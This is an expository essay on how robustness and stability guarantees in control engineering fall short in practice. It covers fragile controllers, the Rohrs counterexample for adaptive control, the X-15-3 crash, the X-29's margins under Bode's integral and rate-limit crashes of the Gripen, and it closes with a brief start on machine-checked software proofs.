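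Widening the set of plants that a controller must cope with usually means it has to act more gently on every plant in the set. The extreme case is no feedback at all, which Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, identifies as the most robust control system for a plant that is stable by itself. Such a system does nothing about disturbances, and it is not an option for a plant that is unstable by itself. Skogestad and Postlethwaite concede that if the worst plant rarely or never occurs, a design for average performance, or one that adapts, may work better.

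A narrow class of plants allows better performance but may not contain the real one. Mathematics can establish how close a given model is to instability, but not whether the loop tolerates the errors that should be expected. According to Lehtomaki, that depends on the physics of the plant and on the modeller's assumptions, and even an engineer who understands both will find it hard to express that knowledge in a form the theorems can use. This is probably the method's central weakness, and a sharper test such as μ does not remove it.

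Outside the class there is no guarantee. Skogestad and Postlethwaite list factors that affect robustness but that their theory leaves out, including failed sensors and actuators, physical limits, and loops that someone opens or closes during operation. The saturated actuator on the Trident submarine would have been one of these.

Even inside the class, the guarantee covers only the proven property. Another controller for a distillation column stays stable with input gain errors of up to 100%. But when one input gain is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, two outputs that should settle at 1 and 0 both rise to about 2.5 before settling. If the output gains can be wrong too, errors of just over 12% make the loop unstable.

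### Fragile controllers

All these results assume that the controller is exactly as designed, but real controllers differ slightly because computers round numbers and electronic components vary. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) showed by examples that optimal and robust design methods, including those based on μ, can produce controllers that fail after vanishingly small changes to their coefficients.

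The controller in their first example was designed to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain, and it tolerated an increase by a factor of 3.5. But a 0.08% loss of gain made the loop unstable, and the phase margin was 0.17 degrees.

Mäkilä replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) that the problem was well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that a different optimisation criterion would easily fix it. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, later went through the examples in detail and criticised how fragility had been measured. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated all the coefficients as a single vector and compared the smallest dangerous change with the vector's length.

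For a controller that holds an object up with a magnet, this measure gave a tolerance of about 10⁻¹³ percent. But the controller's coefficients range from about 1,500 to nearly 10¹⁸, and the dangerous change was almost entirely an 80% cut to the smallest. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary independently by the same percentage, the loop tolerated 6.58%. The margin reported by the critics of robust control was for a set of errors that made little practical sense.

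Their first example is also fragile by the fairer measure. The published controller tolerates changes of only 0.04% in its coefficients, and a version in which Mäkilä corrected a numerical mistake tolerates 0.14%. Moreira and Basilio blame the criterion, which counted only tolerance of gain increases. The plant is unstable without control, so too little gain is as dangerous as too much. They designed a new controller to keep the loop as far as possible from the point −1 in every direction. It tolerates gains from 0.75 to 1.50 times nominal and coefficient changes of 14.2%. A simple controller that Keel and Bhattacharyya had picked arbitrarily tolerates coefficient changes of 11.2%.

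A controller's sensitivity to small errors also depends on how engineers build it, since the same mathematical controller can run as different circuits or programs. *Fragility and robustness* (Paattilammi and Mäkilä, 1999), a case study of a paper machine, accepts that fragility can be a problem when designers choose the design criterion or the implementation carelessly.

The replies show that robust methods need not produce fragile controllers, but the narrower complaint that an optimiser will sacrifice any tolerance its criterion doesn't reward still holds. Keel and Bhattacharyya themselves observed that fragility usually comes with extremely poor gain and phase margins, so an ordinary margin check would have caught the problem in their first controller before anyone built it.

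## Adaptive controllers whose stability proofs assumed too much

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, to suit the plant it is connected to. It can therefore be less cautious than a fixed controller that has to work on a wide class of plants. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, traces the idea to autopilots of the early 1950s, which had to work over such a range of altitudes and speeds that no single set of gains was good enough. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable even when the designer didn't know the plant's coefficients. A few years later, a group at MIT showed that the same controllers could become unstable on almost any real plant, sometimes after a long period with no apparent problems.

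### How the gains adjust themselves

In model-reference adaptive control, the designer writes down a reference model of how the system ought to respond, and the controller adjusts its gains until the plant responds in the same way. *Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) illustrates this with an aircraft's roll:

aileron angle = K₁ × roll rate + K₂ × pilot's command

rate of change of K₁ = −γ₁ × roll rate × e

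rate of change of K₂ = −γ₂ × command × e

Here e is the actual roll rate minus the reference model's, and the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set the speed of adaptation. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than it should, the roll rate and e are both positive, so K₁ falls and the controller applies less aileron in the direction of the roll.

The stability proof is short if the roll rate is the only state and the aileron acts on it directly, with some unknown positive strength b. Ideal values of K₁ and K₂ then exist that would make the aircraft match the reference model exactly. The proof follows the quantity

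V = e² + b × (error in K₁)²/γ₁ + b × (error in K₂)²/γ₂

The adjustment law cancels every term in V's rate of change that contains the unknown gain errors, leaving −2ae², where a is the rate at which a roll dies away in the reference model. V therefore never rises, so the gains stay bounded, and e shrinks to zero. But V stops falling once e is zero, even if the gains are still wrong, so the proof does not show that they reach their ideal values.

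The proofs of the late 1970s extended this result to more complicated plants. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) lists the assumptions those proofs shared. The designer must know an upper limit on the number of poles, which is the number of states in the plant. The designer must also know the exact relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros and roughly counts the stages of lag between input and output. For the gains to reach their ideal values, the command must also vary enough to reveal them.

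Nobody knows the relative degree of a physical plant exactly, because every lag counts towards it, however fast. In an aircraft, the hydraulic actuator, the flexing of the wing and the gyroscope that measures the roll all add lags. These unmodelled dynamics hardly affect slow manoeuvres, but the proofs use the relative degree to ensure that the response of e to a gain error lags by no more than 90 degrees at any frequency. Rohrs and colleagues point out that models predict phase very inaccurately at high frequencies. A more detailed model would only move the problem to a higher frequency.

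### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs and his co-authors, who included the earlier LQG champion Michael Athans, first presented their results at a conference in 1982. Their explanation starts with how the adjustment law handles an oscillation. The law multiplies e by a signal in the loop, adds up the product over time to get a gain, and multiplies that gain by the signal again. If e and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, and these waves are at least partly in step, their product has a positive average, so the running total keeps growing even if e stays the same size. Given enough time, the output of this calculation exceeds its input by any chosen factor, so Rohrs and his colleagues call the calculation an operator of infinite gain.

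The small-gain theorem cannot establish stability for a loop that contains such an operator. The proofs relied on phase instead, because an ever-growing gain does not destabilize the loop if the rest of it never lags by more than 90 degrees. Unmodelled dynamics can increase the lag to 180 degrees at some frequency. An oscillation at that frequency then reinforces itself, and the growing gain eventually makes the loop unstable.

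Rohrs and colleagues tested this on a simulated plant with one slow stage, which the designer knows about, and a fast part that the designer has left out:

nominal model = 2/(s + 1)

true plant = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor does not affect slow signals, and its transients decay 15 times as fast as the nominal model's. The controller's output is k_r times the command plus k_y times the measured output. The ideal gains for the nominal model are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, and the simulations start nearby, at 1.14 and −0.65.

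No negative value of k_y destabilizes the nominal model, but the true plant becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17. A controller with its gains fixed at the ideal values would therefore have a gain margin of 17, well above the usual range. The neglected dynamics are mild by ordinary standards and are dangerous here only because the gains can change.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Time plotted | Result |
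|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 s | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | 20 s | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | Output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant, 3 | 1,120 s | Output settles for a long time, then unstable |

The true plant's lag reaches 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second, and an oscillation at that frequency destabilised the system whether it came from the command or from a disturbance. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees, and a command at that frequency did no visible harm. A disturbance at the same frequency still destabilised the system, because it left a persistent error that made k_y drift.

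The last run is the easiest to follow by hand. The command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero too, and e is simply the measured output. The adjustment law becomes

rate of change of k_y = −e²

A square is never negative, so k_y can only move towards the limit of −17. As it does, the feedback gets stronger and suppresses more of the disturbance. The error, 3/(1 + 2|k_y|), falls from 1.3 at the start to less than 0.09 near the limit. By these equations k_y takes about 800 seconds to reach the limit, and anyone who watched only the error during that time would have seen the control improve. Then the loop begins to oscillate, every swing adds to e², and k_y moves further in the wrong direction.

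A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. A constant disturbance of 0.3 instead of 3 would therefore take about 22 hours to destabilise the system, which is longer than many tests last. They also tried a plant whose fast part was slower and less damped, which changes the limit on k_y to about −4.4. A disturbance one-fifth as large as before then destabilised the system in roughly the same time.

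The assumption about relative degree is false from the start, but this isn't visible in the error until control is nearly lost. Someone could detect the problem earlier from the drifting gain, but only if they recorded it and knew its limit.

### What the counterexample proved

Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper, agreed with the simulations but thought that infinite gain did not capture every aspect of the problem. He explained that a constant command contains too little information to determine two gains. The output settles at the commanded value whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. The ideal pair, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, satisfies this equation, but so do 10.5 and −10, and 20.5 and −20. The last pair is unstable on the true plant. With a constant command, nothing holds the gains at one point on this line, so a disturbance can push them along it.

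A sinusoidal command would determine both gains if its frequency was low enough to avoid the unmodelled dynamics and its amplitude was large enough to outweigh any high-frequency noise. Where the designer cannot choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring how informative it is, and adding a probing signal or switching off adaptation when it is not informative enough. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data" and noted that several practical adaptive systems already did something similar.

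Rohrs and colleagues trace the use of persistently exciting signals back at least to a 1982 paper by Brian Anderson. With enough excitation, errors in the nominal adaptive system decay exponentially, which lets the system tolerate some modelling error and disturbance. They warn, however, that the tolerated amount may be extremely small. The excitation must also be at low frequencies, since the sine wave that destabilized their first simulation would count as exciting by the usual measure. Åström's account better explains the slow drift, while the infinite-gain argument explains why an informative command at 16.1 radians per second still makes the system unstable.

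The criticism became milder over time. In a 1983 version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues wrote that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. They also thanked two researchers for finding errors in their own initial simulations. In the 1985 paper, they accepted the algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could take over, and they asked how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones. The counterexample showed that the published proofs gave no reason to expect these algorithms to remain stable on a real plant, though it did not show that every adaptive controller would fail.

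### Repairs and what they assume

Later designs limit the drift in several ways, and the run with a constant disturbance of 3 shows the information each requires. A dead zone stops the adjustment while the error is below a threshold. In this run, a threshold of 1 would stop k_y at −1, but a threshold of 0.05 would not stop it before the loop becomes unstable, because the error is still above 0.08 at that point. The designer therefore needs a sound upper bound on the disturbance to choose the threshold.

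Leakage adds a term that pulls the gains back towards zero. If the pull is 1% of the gain per second, k_y settles near −5.8, but at 0.01% per second k_y passes the limit. Leakage also pulls the gains away from their ideal values when there is no disturbance, and gains of zero are unsafe if the plant is unstable without control.

Projection confines the gains to a range chosen in advance. Here, a range ending at −10 would prevent the slow drift from causing instability, but one ending at −20 would not. The designer has to know that the range includes suitable gains for the true plant and excludes dangerous ones. Even this may not be enough when adaptation is fast. In the first simulation, the system diverged while the gains still had values that would have been safe if held constant.

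L1 adaptive control passes the adaptive command through a low-pass filter, which keeps most of it away from the frequencies where unmodelled dynamics matter. Hovakimyan describes this as separating adaptation from robustness, since the controller can estimate quickly without acting quickly. The designer still needs bounds on the uncertain coefficients and some idea of the frequency at which the unmodelled dynamics begin.

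These methods still require assumptions about the plant, but they replace an exact count of its lags, which nobody can supply, with bounds that an engineer can estimate and choose generously.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. On 15 November 1967 the third aircraft, X-15-3, broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal flight accident to a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive control system.

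That system, Honeywell's MH-96, came before the proofs of the 1970s and worked differently from the model-reference designs of that period. It monitored oscillations in the frequency range where instability was expected. It lowered the gain when it detected them and raised the gain otherwise, so the gain stayed as high as stability seemed to allow. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional systems. But nobody had proved that the MH-96 was stable, so the accident was not the failure of a proved guarantee.

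Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in a 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They represented the electrical disturbance during the flight as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The MH-96 also fell into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation of fixed size, which stopped it from correcting the pitch.

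The simulation did not reproduce Adams rocking the wings too far during a planned manoeuvre or his later recovery from the spin. It also used a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot. The study therefore shows that a large one-sided loss of control could have caused much of what happened, but not that X-15-3 suffered one.

NASA's reviewers worked from the flight's telemetry and radio record. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) places the start of the trouble one minute after launch, when the motor of a newly installed experiment began to arc in the thin air. According to NASA (2015), the motor was a commercial part, and the designers did not know it contained a high-voltage component. The motor had flown at lower altitudes without incident, and they assumed it would be safe at any altitude.

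The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes, and according to Barshi and colleagues, Adams had no reliable control during that time. He reported malfunction lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept telling him that he looked good. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and his control inputs suggest that he mistook one for the other. He was in a spin 234 seconds after launch. He came out of it 29 seconds later into an inverted dive, and after another seven seconds the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits of travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

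Barshi and colleagues list the untested equipment, the aircraft's design and ground control's failure to alert the pilot as causes. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. Yet they conclude that the loads from its oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the system when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when there were clear signs of malfunction. On this evidence, the adaptive system did not start the accident but did prevent a final chance of recovery. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise treats the electrical, control and instrument failures together, because they affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's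 motion.

### The provably correct redesign

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern replacement for the MH-96, which they called provably correct. It adds an adaptive command to a set of LQR controllers, limits the size of its adaptive gains and allows for actuators that reach the end of their travel. It stayed stable and completed the manoeuvre in the same simulated failure. They concluded from this that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, "without a single exception".

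The simulation cannot support that claim. It tests a loss of effectiveness in one surface, a failure that the paper's equations explicitly include. The proof needs the direction in which each control acts, the actuators' travel limits and a bound on the adaptive gains. It also relies on linear approximations around the planned flight path, which provide little information about a spin. The controller feeds back angle of attack and sideslip, but the simulation ignores sensor dynamics, and the real pilot was flying with his instrument malfunction lights on.

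The paper describes limits on how far the surfaces can move but not on how fast, and in the real limit cycle they were moving at their maximum rate. A rate limit makes a surface lag behind its command, which reduces the loop's phase margin. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) later addressed this problem by adding a filter for the rate limits and modifying the adaptation to allow for them. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) was already worded more carefully. It describes how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash, and it names the redesign after the features it includes.

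NASA took a more conservative route with the Space Launch System, its Moon rocket. An adaptive part strengthens the response of an ordinary fixed-gain controller when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. According to NASA, engineers chose a simple algorithm with direct ties to classical stability margins and tested it on an F/A-18 aircraft in 2013, over more than 100 trajectories like the rocket's. They studied the X-15 accident in parallel. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) follows the design to its first launch, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission.

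## Unstable aircraft that could not meet their required margins

Some plants allow only small margins, whatever controller the engineers choose. One was the X-29, an American research aircraft that first flew in 1984. Standard military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of 2). Several teams looked for an acceptable controller with these margins, and none found one. Stein (2003) explained the difficulty with a back-of-the-envelope calculation in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture later published as an article.

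### Reasons to build an unstable aircraft

An aircraft is unstable in pitch when its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. If the nose rises slightly, the lift increases and pushes the nose up further. Designers can prevent this by putting the lift behind the centre of gravity, but then the tail has to push down to keep the aircraft level, which cancels some of the wing's lift. The tail also adds weight. A less stable design loses less lift, can use a lighter tail, and responds faster to the controls, provided that a computer keeps correcting its pitch.

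The X-29 had forward-swept wings and a pair of small control surfaces, called canards, just ahead of them. Its designers wanted it to be modestly unstable at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts moves far back as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, so an aircraft that is modestly unstable above that speed is highly unstable below it.

Stein puts the X-29's unstable pole at up to 6 radians per second. With an unstable pole p, a deviation grows by itself in proportion to e^(pt), so at p = 6 it doubles about every 0.12 seconds. Gera (1986), in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, gives a doubling time of 0.14 seconds and recalls that before the first flight the aircraft seemed like "a reversed weather vane". Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

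### Bode's integral

The sensitivity function, S, measures how much feedback shrinks or amplifies a disturbance at each frequency. If the size of S is 0.1, feedback shrinks the disturbance to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and if it is 2, feedback doubles it. S also measures how close the loop is to instability. When the loop's frequency response is plotted in the complex plane, the point −1 marks the verge of instability, and the distance from −1 at any frequency is 1 divided by the size of S. A peak sensitivity of 2 therefore means that the plot comes within half a unit of −1.

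Bode's integral, which takes its name from the engineer Hendrik Bode, adds up the natural logarithm of the size of S over all frequencies. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it makes things worse. For every controller that stabilises the loop, the total is the same:

∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles)

The total is zero for a stable plant, so improvement at some frequencies exactly balances deterioration at others, while for an unstable plant the deterioration is always larger. Stein calls the quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who leaves a mound somewhere for every hole.

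Suppose a loop cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second and spreads the resulting amplification evenly between 1 and 10 radians per second. It amplifies disturbances in that upper range by 29% if the plant is stable, and by 83% if the plant has an unstable pole at 1 radian per second.

This rule does not apply to an LQR loop with every state measured, because this form of the integral requires a relative degree of at least 2 and the loop has a relative degree of 1. Its frequency response never comes closer to −1 than a distance of 1, so it does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Real sensors and actuators add lags that raise the relative degree.

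Few engineers at the time knew the result well. As a student in the 1960s, Stein came across the version for stable plants only once, in an optional reading. He first heard of the version for unstable plants in 1983.

### Stein's formula

Stein argues that a designer can't make the deterioration harmless by spreading it thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, although theory allows it, because the loop would have to behave very precisely over a wide range and physical hardware doesn't. He therefore defines the available bandwidth as the frequency up to which the real loop can stay close to its design. Beyond that frequency, the engineer can count only on the loop's response dying away. In the language of uncertainty classes, the available bandwidth is the range in which the model's relative error is well below 100%.

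Stein looked for the tightest limit in the X-29's hardware. By his estimates, the sensors were good up to 120 radians per second, the aerodynamic model up to 100 and the actuators up to 70. The flight computer could pass signals faithfully only up to 30 or 40, and the fuselage began to bend at about 40. He used 40 as the limit for the whole loop.

He then assumed a favourable shape for S. Up to a frequency W1, where the aircraft needs good control, S rises in proportion to frequency until it reaches a peak M. It stays at M up to the available bandwidth Wa, since a dip there would force a higher peak somewhere else. Above Wa it is 1, so its logarithm is zero. The two lower ranges contribute

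from 0 to W1: W1 × (ln M − 1)

from W1 to Wa: (Wa − W1) × ln M

These add up to Wa × ln M − W1, which must equal πp. Solving for M gives

M = exp((πp + W1)/Wa)

With p = 6, W1 = 3 and Wa = 40, the exponent is 21.85/40, or 0.546, and the peak is 1.73, so the loop comes within 0.58 of −1. A distance of 1 guarantees an LQR loop a phase margin of 60 degrees, and by the same geometry a distance of 0.58 guarantees only about 34 degrees. A guarantee of 45 degrees would need a peak no higher than 1.31, which would have required the X-29 to have an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second or an unstable pole of about 2.5.

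The same formula explains why short sticks are hard to balance. Stein estimates that a person can control movements up to 10 or 15 radians per second. With a limit of 12 and W1 set to zero, the peak is about 2.1 for a four-foot stick and 4.4 for a one-foot stick. At 4.4, the loop is so close to −1 that a small slip is enough to make the stick fall.

A loop can have more phase margin than its peak guarantees, so the formula does not prove that 45 degrees was impossible. Stein also worked out a loop of nearly this shape that engineers could build. Its phase margin was 35 degrees, and its response closely matched the one NASA measured in flight.

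### Flying under an exemption

Grumman designed the X-29's control laws, with supporting work at Honeywell, where Stein worked, and at several other places. According to Stein, all the teams used automated design methods early on, which obscured the limit. Only late in the process, after heated arguments about what different teams were doing wrong, did they realise that the aircraft was "almost too unstable to control" with its hardware. No team found an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew only because it was given what Stein calls "special specification relief".

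NASA measured the margins that remained. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at a steadily changing frequency while the aircraft radioed signals from inside the control loop to the ground, where computers calculated the loop's gain and phase at each frequency. Gera and Bosworth (1987) showed in *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests on a highly augmented, statically unstable airplane* that this method works even for an aircraft this unstable. The X-29 controlled its pitch with three sets of surfaces and several sensors, but the feedback signals all came together at one point in the software, so engineers could describe the pitch loop with ordinary gain and phase margins.

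Gera reports that the measured margins were within 1.5 decibels and 3 degrees of the predictions in the first seven months of tests. A 25% increase in the loop's gain was easier to see in these measurements than in a plot of the aircraft's movements. Under the test team's rules, any unexpected difference between flight data and prediction was reason enough to stop trying new speeds and altitudes until someone explained it.

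At first this analysis took one to three days, so the team could clear only one new condition per flight. *Real-Time Flight Test Analysis and Display Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft* (Hicks and Petersen, 1988) describes a later system that compared measured and predicted margins during flight. Engineers used it to decide whether to proceed to the next test point. At one flight condition the measured and predicted margins did not agree well, and the team changed the gain of the pitch loop to restore an adequate margin.

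The original designers had limited how sharply the aircraft could pitch because they were unsure of their models. Flight tests later confirmed or corrected those models, so Bosworth and Cox adjusted the gains for a quicker response at two flight conditions, with minimum margins of 6 decibels and 40 degrees. *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (1989) describes their work. The X-29 programme ended in 1992 after 374 flights, without an accident.

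### Margins that vanish in large manoeuvres

All these margins describe movements small enough for the control surfaces to do what the computer commands, but a surface can only move so fast. When NASA prepared the second X-29 for flight at high angles of attack, feedback gains that stabilised the linear models made the aircraft unstable in a fuller simulation because the ailerons had reached their maximum speed. Bauer, Clarke and Burken (1995), in *Flight Test of the X-29A at High Angle of Attack*, report that the designers kept the gains at a reasonable level and accepted limited rocking of the wings.

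A limit on how fast a control surface can move makes it lag behind its command. If a command swings smoothly back and forth and, at its fastest, requires the surface to move 2.2 times as fast as it can, the surface moves constantly at full speed and reverses only when the returning command reaches its position. It lags the command by 45 degrees and covers only about 70% of the commanded distance. The weaker response is also dangerous for an unstable aircraft, because the controls need a certain minimum gain to hold the nose in place.

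Limits on the controls also mean that an unstable aircraft can recover only from small enough deviations. In the simplest case, a deviation x grows at the rate px, and the controls can push it back at a rate of at most U. Once x exceeds U/p, no controller can bring it back. Stein simulated his X-29 loop with a limit on how fast the surfaces could move. Small commands produced a normal response, though with a large overshoot. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and a slight further increase then made the aircraft diverge. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) calls this kind of onset "cliff-like".

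The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, first flew in December 1988 and crashed on landing the following February. It is unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds, though Stein estimated that it was only about half as unstable as the X-29. The official explanation for the crash was an unstable oscillation in which the actuators saturated. Saab, the manufacturer, redesigned and retested the control laws, but a Gripen with the new design crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons.

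Saab engineers Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997) later wrote in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* that the flight control system typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees. The software limits how fast commands can change so that the hydraulics never reach their own limit, but the software limiter also adds lag when it saturates. This lag drastically reduces the margin and makes a pilot-induced oscillation more likely, in which the pilot's corrections take effect so late that they reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

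Saab's remedy was phase compensation, which makes the rate-limited command reverse direction at about the same time as the original command. The control surface can't move any faster, but it no longer spends part of each swing moving in the wrong direction. The redesign after the second crash succeeded, and Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996.

Saab also tested the aircraft with far more extreme control inputs. Between 1995 and 2000, Tormalm, Bergström and their colleagues ran large batches of simulations to find the most dangerous combinations of full stick and pedal movements, and test pilots then flew the worst ones (Tormalm and Bergström, 2000, *The Use of Desktop Simulations in the Carefree Manoeuvring Flight Test Program*). In the first phase of these tests, the engineers raised the normal limit on the aircraft's angle to the airflow to check that the control system could cope with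 overshoots and faulty measurements.

The Gripen had the larger nominal margin, at 45 degrees against about 35 for the X-29 in its worst conditions. But the X-29's engineers knew how far their aircraft fell short of the requirement, and they checked the margin as they moved to new flight conditions. The Gripen's 45 degrees was correct for small movements, and gentle flight gave no sign of how little margin would remain during a large one. After the first crash, Saab knew about the hazard but wrongly believed that the redesign had dealt with it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the X-29 was a research aircraft whose test team rehearsed each flight in a simulator, which also helped make its exemption defensible.

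Stein reads the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as another loss of control over an unstable system. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules forbade sustained running at low power, but no reliable hardware enforced them, and the operators could switch off automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the control rods went in at their maximum speed, which was too slow. Stein warns that his account is very simplified and that the interpretation is his own.

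### NASA's recalculation

In 2025 Grauer, a NASA engineer, re-examined Stein's figures. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* uses detailed linear models of the X-29 at three speeds, modeling each speed once with the normal digital controller and once with the analog backup. The table compares the peak sensitivity in those models with the peak that Stein's formula gives for the same unstable pole, with W1 = 3 and Wa = 40.

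| Speed and controller | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak by formula | Peak in model | Phase margin | Smaller gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, digital | 1.51 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 49.2° | 9.6 dB |
| Mach 0.26, analog | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 45.6° | 6.6 dB |
| Mach 0.70, digital | 2.86 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 45.0° | 8.1 dB |
| Mach 0.70, analog | 3.05 | 1.37 | 1.7 | 39.2° | 8.0 dB |
| Mach 0.90, digital | 5.12 | 1.61 | 2.7 | 35.0° | 5.0 dB |
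| Mach 0.90, analog | 5.18 | 1.62 | 2.0 | 35.4° | 4.3 dB |

Stein was right that the most unstable conditions miss the specification, but his formula overstates the aircraft's robustness. The peak is also a poor guide to the phase margin. At Mach 0.70, the digital controller has a peak of 1.8, higher than the 1.73 Stein's formula gives at his design point, yet it still reaches a phase margin of 45 degrees. The upper gain margin occurs at 25 to 31 radians per second in these models, and Gera considered the flight data questionable above 30. The flight tests therefore checked the phase margin, which occurs at lower frequencies, more reliably than the upper gain margin.

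Grauer agrees that 40 radians per second was a fair value for the available bandwidth, but for different reasons from Stein's. NASA documents list the first bending modes at about 70 radians per second, not 40. The computer ran at 80 cycles per second but alternated between the pitch controls and the roll and yaw controls, so each set ran at 40 cycles per second, which was still fast enough. The main limit was the actuators, whose slowest part began to lag at about 20 radians per second.

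The controller then recovered some of the lost frequency range. For the analog system at Mach 0.70, Grauer estimated the available bandwidth by fitting Stein's idealised shape to the model's sensitivity. The estimate was about 25 radians per second for the basic loop. Adding the sensor and the filters that suppress structural vibration reduced it to 16, and adding a lead network, a filter that offsets lag, raised it to 40. Bode's integral was 9.5872 in all three cases, which matches π times the unstable pole to all four decimal places.

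Stein had insisted that the available bandwidth, Wa, depends only on the hardware, not on the controller. He and Grauer disagree partly because they define it differently. Stein defined it as the frequency up to which engineers can trust the model, whereas Grauer's fit shows the frequency at which a particular controller stops affecting disturbances. But the disagreement also matters for Stein's claim that a short calculation at the outset would have spared the teams their arguments. Grauer thinks that an engineer working before the controller existed should probably have used the actuators' 20 radians per second. The formula then gives a peak of about 3 and a guaranteed phase margin of only 19 degrees, which is far too pessimistic, so the teams would probably have argued about the value of Wa instead.

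Grauer wanted to apply the method to the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to fly supersonically with a quieter sonic boom. The X-59's worst unstable pole is about 3.1 radians per second, roughly half Stein's figure for the X-29. But its structure begins to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, which leaves a narrow range for control and rules out the lead filter that had helped the X-29's backup system.

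Grauer studied the X-59 at 203 flight conditions, all with the weight distribution that makes it least stable. Assuming an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second, a natural guess from the hardware, made the aircraft look more robust than it did in its models. At one design point, two ways of fitting the sensitivity curve gave available bandwidths of 15.7 and 31.1 radians per second. Grauer concludes that Stein's analysis gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits, and prefers to calculate margins directly from detailed models and run simulations with many random variations.

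The directly calculated margins fell below 45 degrees and 6 decibels in large parts of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes the aircraft is meant to fly. Grauer still judged them adequate because the project had lowered its requirements. The original requirements came from general military specifications, which have to cover an aircraft's entire service life, and an engineering analysis had produced lower ones for the X-59 and its mission. The margins at the sensors and the tests that varied several loops at once also showed no severe loss of robustness.

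This is a reasonable argument for an exemption. The military's reasons for having margins include ageing, wear and maintenance mistakes, all of which should affect a research aircraft flown for a few years under close supervision less than a fleet in service for decades. But Grauer's paper gives neither the new levels nor the analysis behind them, so a reader cannot tell how much model error the X-59's margins still allow for.

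## Software proved correct and the faults found in it afterwards

The X-29's engineers could measure in flight how much margin they had left. A program has no comparable margin, since one wrong character can break it completely. But software suits proof better than aircraft do, because a program is itself a mathematical object, while the equations for an aircraft only approximate it. A proof can therefore cover the exact instructions the computer will run. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the things around the program.

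A machine-checked proof begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. People or software tools write a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step. Tests can only sample the inputs. But the proof covers only what the specification requires. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

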